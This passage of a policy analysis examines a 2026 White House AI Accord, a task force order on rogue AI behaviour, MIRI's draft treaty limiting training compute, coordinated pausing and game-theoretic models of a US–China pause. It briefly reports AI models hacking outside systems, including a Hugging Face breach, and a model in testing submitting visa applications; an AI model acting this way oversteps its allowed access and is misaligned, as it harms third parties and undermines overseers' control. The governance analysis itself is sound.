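The Accord's clause on internal controls comes closest to limiting development. It covers training as well as deployment, and includes cyber, biological and chemical risks. A company whose model kept breaking into other systems during training would have to act, and might have to stop the run. But the clause sets no threshold, such as a level of compute or capability, at which training must stop, and it leaves the remedy to the company. The Accord also does not prevent a company from using its best model to build the next one. OpenAI's own 30-minute rule is stricter, because it specifies when staff should pause.

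The deadlines do not change this. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" and have "minimum internal standards" in place a month later. The auditors may start before there are standards to audit against. They could use that month to help improve the standards, but the companies will choose both the auditors and the minimum standards. No deadline had arrived when Stan reported on them in early December.

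Enforcement is weak. Before the Accord came out, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). But the Accord created no new regulatory requirements, so a company that misses a date may be embarrassed but has broken no law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

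The board committee could still be useful, because executives would find it harder to ignore a warning that also went to independent board members, who would be responsible for making sure someone dealt with it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The committee would have helped with the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face breach, but it would help much less with a danger that nobody at the company had noticed.

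Of the advocates' aims, the Accord does most to advance reducing harm from existing models, including unreleased ones. Shared standards might also ease the race slightly, because a company that spends money on safety would fall less far behind if its rivals had to spend it too. But the six companies can still train models as fast as they like. The public gains very little control, since the auditors and internal teams report to each company's board.

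Basu describes the Accord as formal approval for the industry to regulate itself. Sacks seemed satisfied with that, and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Amodei, whom Basu calls the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, signed but told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". It does not include the joint slowdown he had asked for 17 days earlier.

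### The task force's order on rogue behaviour

In October the task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and to remedy it immediately, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The order followed an incident at Anthropic in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model in testing had submitted visa applications. Gold calls the order a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

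Unlike the Accord, this order has a trigger, and the incident that prompted it happened during testing. If officials apply the order to unreleased models, they could learn about failures that companies might otherwise keep to themselves. An immediate remedy could also mean suspending a model's internal use or a training run. But the order applies only after something has gone wrong, so it would not slow a company whose models were rapidly becoming more capable and had not yet misbehaved in a way anyone noticed. Advocates such as Yudkowsky worry most about that situation.

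The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle rapid AI development. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Under the last topic, the council could look beyond misuse and examine training and internal deployment.

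## What a limit on capability growth would require

The White House Accord asks companies to monitor training but sets no point at which training must stop. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI proposed such a point in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They accept that the political will for this does not exist yet and call the draft's numbers best guesses.

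### Limits on training and chips

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller runs face no oversight. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the limit, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above it. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

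To get approval for a training run, a developer would have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. The treaty's technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying capabilities. It could also exempt work such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the limit, unless the United States or China objected.

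A developer might try to get around the ban by training an existing model further instead of starting a new one, so the draft caps such training at 10²³ FLOP.

Enforcing these limits depends on knowing where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely. The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the two thresholds, and the draft's estimate of when authorities would have registered them.

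| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The line is set at 16 chips because someone hiding that many would need two years to reach the banned amount of computation. But the margins are thin. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to declare every covered cluster, while the schedule in the appendix puts registration of the smallest ones in the second year. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A thousand of those, hidden in one network, could complete a run of the banned size in 12 days.

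### Inspection

Data centres with more than 10,000 H100s are easy to find on satellite images because of their size, electrical substations and heat. Authorities would need sales records, interviews and whistleblowers to find smaller clusters. New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

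Inspectors would also have to check what the chips are doing. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does. Connecting the chips with slow cables can therefore make large-scale training impractical while still allowing inference. Cameras, power readings and rerunning declared work would provide further evidence. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

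Countries could request inspections of suspected secret sites, up to 20 a year in any one country, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the treaty's Executive Council must approve each inspection unanimously, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would still have its intelligence services, and would probably treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. The draft allows countries to respond to a serious violation with sanctions first and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on the hardware.

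### Why a compute cap is not enough

A compute cap alone would not pause AI development, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Suppose the cap stays at 10²⁴ FLOP and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the cap, so the largest legal training run would match it after about 5.7 years. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, this takes 2.7 years, and if it falls sixtyfold, the highest estimate in *The Closing Window*, it takes 1.5. Progress could also be slower or come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

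The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses such as drug discovery would stay legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think that without these limits even consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

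Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, by one estimate, so tracking many of them might be feasible. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without anyone noticing. Rules for human researchers would also be far less effective once AI models could do the research.

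### Continued use of existing models

The draft lets people keep using the models that exist when the treaty takes effect, so they would lose much less from a halt. Scher and colleagues thought this was safe because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to help much with building superintelligence.

That assumption is much weaker now. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. The authors themselves write that once a model can substantially automate AI research, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models. Controlling use is much harder, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run, and nobody knows how to prove that a company has deleted every copy. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to require monitoring of how AI companies use their own models.

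### Pausing after a failed test

A pause could instead begin when a test reveals a dangerous capability. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed this in 2023 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
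3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains and studies the model, tries to make it safer and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 covered part of the second step. Under the full scheme, OpenAI's finding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities could also have required Anthropic and Google to pause work on similar models.

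Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause, which rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or the law. Depending on the version, each company, the companies together, the auditor or a regulator decides when work can resume. Public pressure would be the easiest to arrange and the least reliable. A contract between competitors might break antitrust law, which a shared auditor could help to avoid. Alaga and Schuett don't define what counts as dangerous, which models count as similar or how safe is safe enough, so companies would have a lot of room to argue about all three.

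The scheme restricts much less than MIRI's draft because it starts only after someone has built a dangerous model. It also does not limit total compute. Alaga and Schuett repeat advice that developers should plan other projects for chips that a pause leaves idle. Doing so makes a pause cheaper, but it can also speed up the company's other research, as happened at OpenAI in August.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

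During the pause, both countries declare their compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is transparent. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime its "linchpin" in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten.

Under Plan A, life would still change very quickly before the pause. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, mentions that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Plan A also keeps advancing research on AI alignment and control, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*, which contrasts Plan A with a complete and permanent pause, which the group calls Plan S.

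MIRI's draft would halt development before AI can automate AI research, while Plan A would let it continue until AI matches the best human experts. Such models could greatly help safety research if people could trust or at least control them. Scher and colleagues doubt this, and expect early human-level systems to be too weak to solve alignment quickly and more capable ones to be more dangerous if misaligned. On that view, Plan A pauses too late. Someone more confident about controlling expert-level AI would think MIRI's halt gives up the best available help with safety research.

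### Why a pause gets harder to keep

If companies stop research during a five-year pause but keep buying chips, a country that starts cheating late in the pause can do the forbidden work faster than one that starts early. The economist Li Gan models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), assuming that compute doubles every six months. In the model, extra compute has diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only once a year.

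Suppose two countries are equally advanced, and cheating benefits a country only after it has done an amount of research that takes 12 months at the start of the pause. A country that begins cheating d months into the pause needs 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months to do the same research. This time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two.

In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other. If it cheats at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. It needs more than six because about 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes. After two years of pausing, the gap is the same size, but the follower could close it in 5.7 months by cheating.

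The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own research within that time. To see whether both countries would still agree to a pause, Gan gives each a payoff of 2.5 if both keep it, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if there is an open race. A cheater has some chance p of being caught in time and ending up in the race, so cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which equals 2.5 when p is about 32%. As the time available shrinks, keeping p at 32% takes more monitoring, and both countries have to pay for it.

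| Months into the pause | Months a cheater needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff left from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The remaining payoff falls below 1 at month 18.9, after which both countries would do better in a race. Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the agreement extends from month 18.9 to month 25.5. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

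These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are less reliable than the general pattern. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, because in the model the leader restarts after a planned 36-month pause and still reaches top-expert AI first. MIRI's draft offers a partial remedy by allowing the Executive Council to limit yearly chip production, which would make it harder to break out of the agreement quickly.

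### Keeping the option open

Governments could prepare for a limit without imposing one yet. *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, recommends that they do five things:

- Find existing AI chips at home and abroad, fight smuggling and require new chips to report their location. Governments could also steer small buyers towards renting compute in large data centres.
- Keep chip production concentrated in a few places, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment.
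- Pay for or require monitoring that can tell training from inference even when a government tries to fool it.
- Track what AI models can do, especially in AI research, through mandatory reports, whistleblower protection and perhaps inspectors based at the companies.
- Begin diplomacy, above all between the United States and China, for example by exchanging the locations of large data centres.

The argument for starting early is that some changes are almost impossible to reverse. Once a more efficient training method is known, nobody can make people forget it, and a government may learn only afterwards which improvement made monitoring unworkable. These preparations are much less burdensome than a pause and would also help governments that only want to slow development or require certain safety methods. However, they still require countries to share information they now keep secret.

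### Defection and the race with China

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to show that whether countries will pause depends on how much they fear losing control of superintelligence. Critics often argue that neither country will pause because each gains by continuing while the other pauses. In the paper's model, two countries each choose once whether to race or pause. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system, which harms both countries. A pausing country that wins always keeps control.

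Suppose two states are equally capable, and that winning safely is worth 1 to a state, losing safely is worth 0, and losing control is worth −C. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of eventually winning safely, so pausing is worth 0.5. When there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning to about 82%, but with a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 when C exceeds about 1.6. Neither state therefore gains by breaking a mutual pause if losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good.

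Pausing while the other state races requires much more fear. Under the same assumptions, the paper's formulas put that threshold at about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other, so inspections could determine which occurs. If one state is well ahead, the weaker one may keep racing even when the stronger one prefers to pause.

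The model shows that a pause does not always go against a country's interests, but it does not show that the United States and China now fear losing control enough to pause. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, but much of their evidence consists of open letters, polls and summits from 2023 and 2024. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that he sees the prize as very large, which raises both thresholds. Anthony Aguirre and one other author are affiliated with FLI, which wants such a pause.

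### Pausing alone

None of this helps a company that pauses alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without stopping developers elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

A leading company that pauses may stay ahead for somewhat longer than its lead suggests. In Gan's example, a six-month lead lasts 12 months, but this assumes the follower has much less research capacity of its own. A follower with as much compute as the leader and no need to copy it would catch up in 4.4 months. American AI companies are probably closer to this second case. A pause by one company can give it time to fix a particular fault, as OpenAI did in August, but is much too short for the decades of safety research that MIRI thinks may be necessary.

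### Worldwide surveillance

The Internet Governance Project objects that enforcing a pause would require worldwide surveillance. MIRI's draft answers this fairly well for chips, noting that very few private individuals own more than 16 H100s and that governments already closely monitor some private businesses, such as nuclear power plants.

The objection is stronger against the limits on research, because interviewing scientists and tracking their jobs intrudes on people rather than buildings. But dropping those limits would not necessarily reduce surveillance. As algorithms improved, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller computers, so governments that chose not to watch a few thousand researchers now would have to watch many more computer owners later.

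Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the current course is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control the most powerful technology in the world. This comparison will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. Others would be accepting surveillance that is sure to happen in order to prevent a concentration of power they consider unlikely.

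### Ending a pause

Chips that accumulate during a pause could cause a sudden jump in capability when it ends. If compute doubles every six months, there will be about 1,000 times as much after five years. A six-month pause would only double it, so this objection applies mainly to long pauses. In response, PauseAI proposes restricting improvements in computing hardware as well. MIRI's draft would restrict research on more efficient AI chips and allow limits on production. Both measures reduce the jump but make the pause more expensive.

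Raising the compute limit in steps would also help, because developers could not use all the accumulated chips at once. Finke recommends this, but someone still has to decide when each step is safe. Finke reviewed earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that stated when success would end the agreement. They mostly set rules for countries that want to leave early.

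The pause in MIRI's draft would last indefinitely. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed on methods for aligning superintelligence, and there were strong controls on misuse. Finke proposes a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. Countries might find this easier to sign, since they would not have to agree on the conditions beforehand. But if developers expected the pause to end on a certain date, they could spend it preparing to race.

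The two designs also differ on withdrawal. Finke suggests four months' notice, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. MIRI's draft requires 12 months, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters. Countries would be more willing to join an agreement they could leave quickly, but a country that left after four months and kept its chips could use all of them to start racing at once.

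### The part played by release control

None of these designs relies on staged release to slow development. In *Coordinated pausing*, staged release is one of the safeguards a developer might add in the fourth step, after stopping work on a dangerous model and studying it. Controlling access also makes the second and third steps possible. Nobody can recall published weights, so Alaga and Schuett want developers not to publish the weights of frontier models.

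Developers have already published the weights of many models trained above the limit in MIRI's draft, so the draft allows people to keep using those models and caps only further training. That is tolerable as long as the models are not very dangerous. If a developer published a model that could automate AI research, people could run it on clusters too small for inspectors to monitor, and a later halt to training would achieve much less. *The Closing Window* says such a release would be almost impossible to reverse. If only a few organisations had received the weights, authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further, though they could not be sure that nobody had made another copy.

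A future limit on development therefore depends more on whether companies publish their models' weights than on whether customers get access to hosted models a few weeks sooner or later. The White House's review framework reportedly covers only closed models, so it leaves out the open-weight releases, which could do the most to make such a limit impossible.
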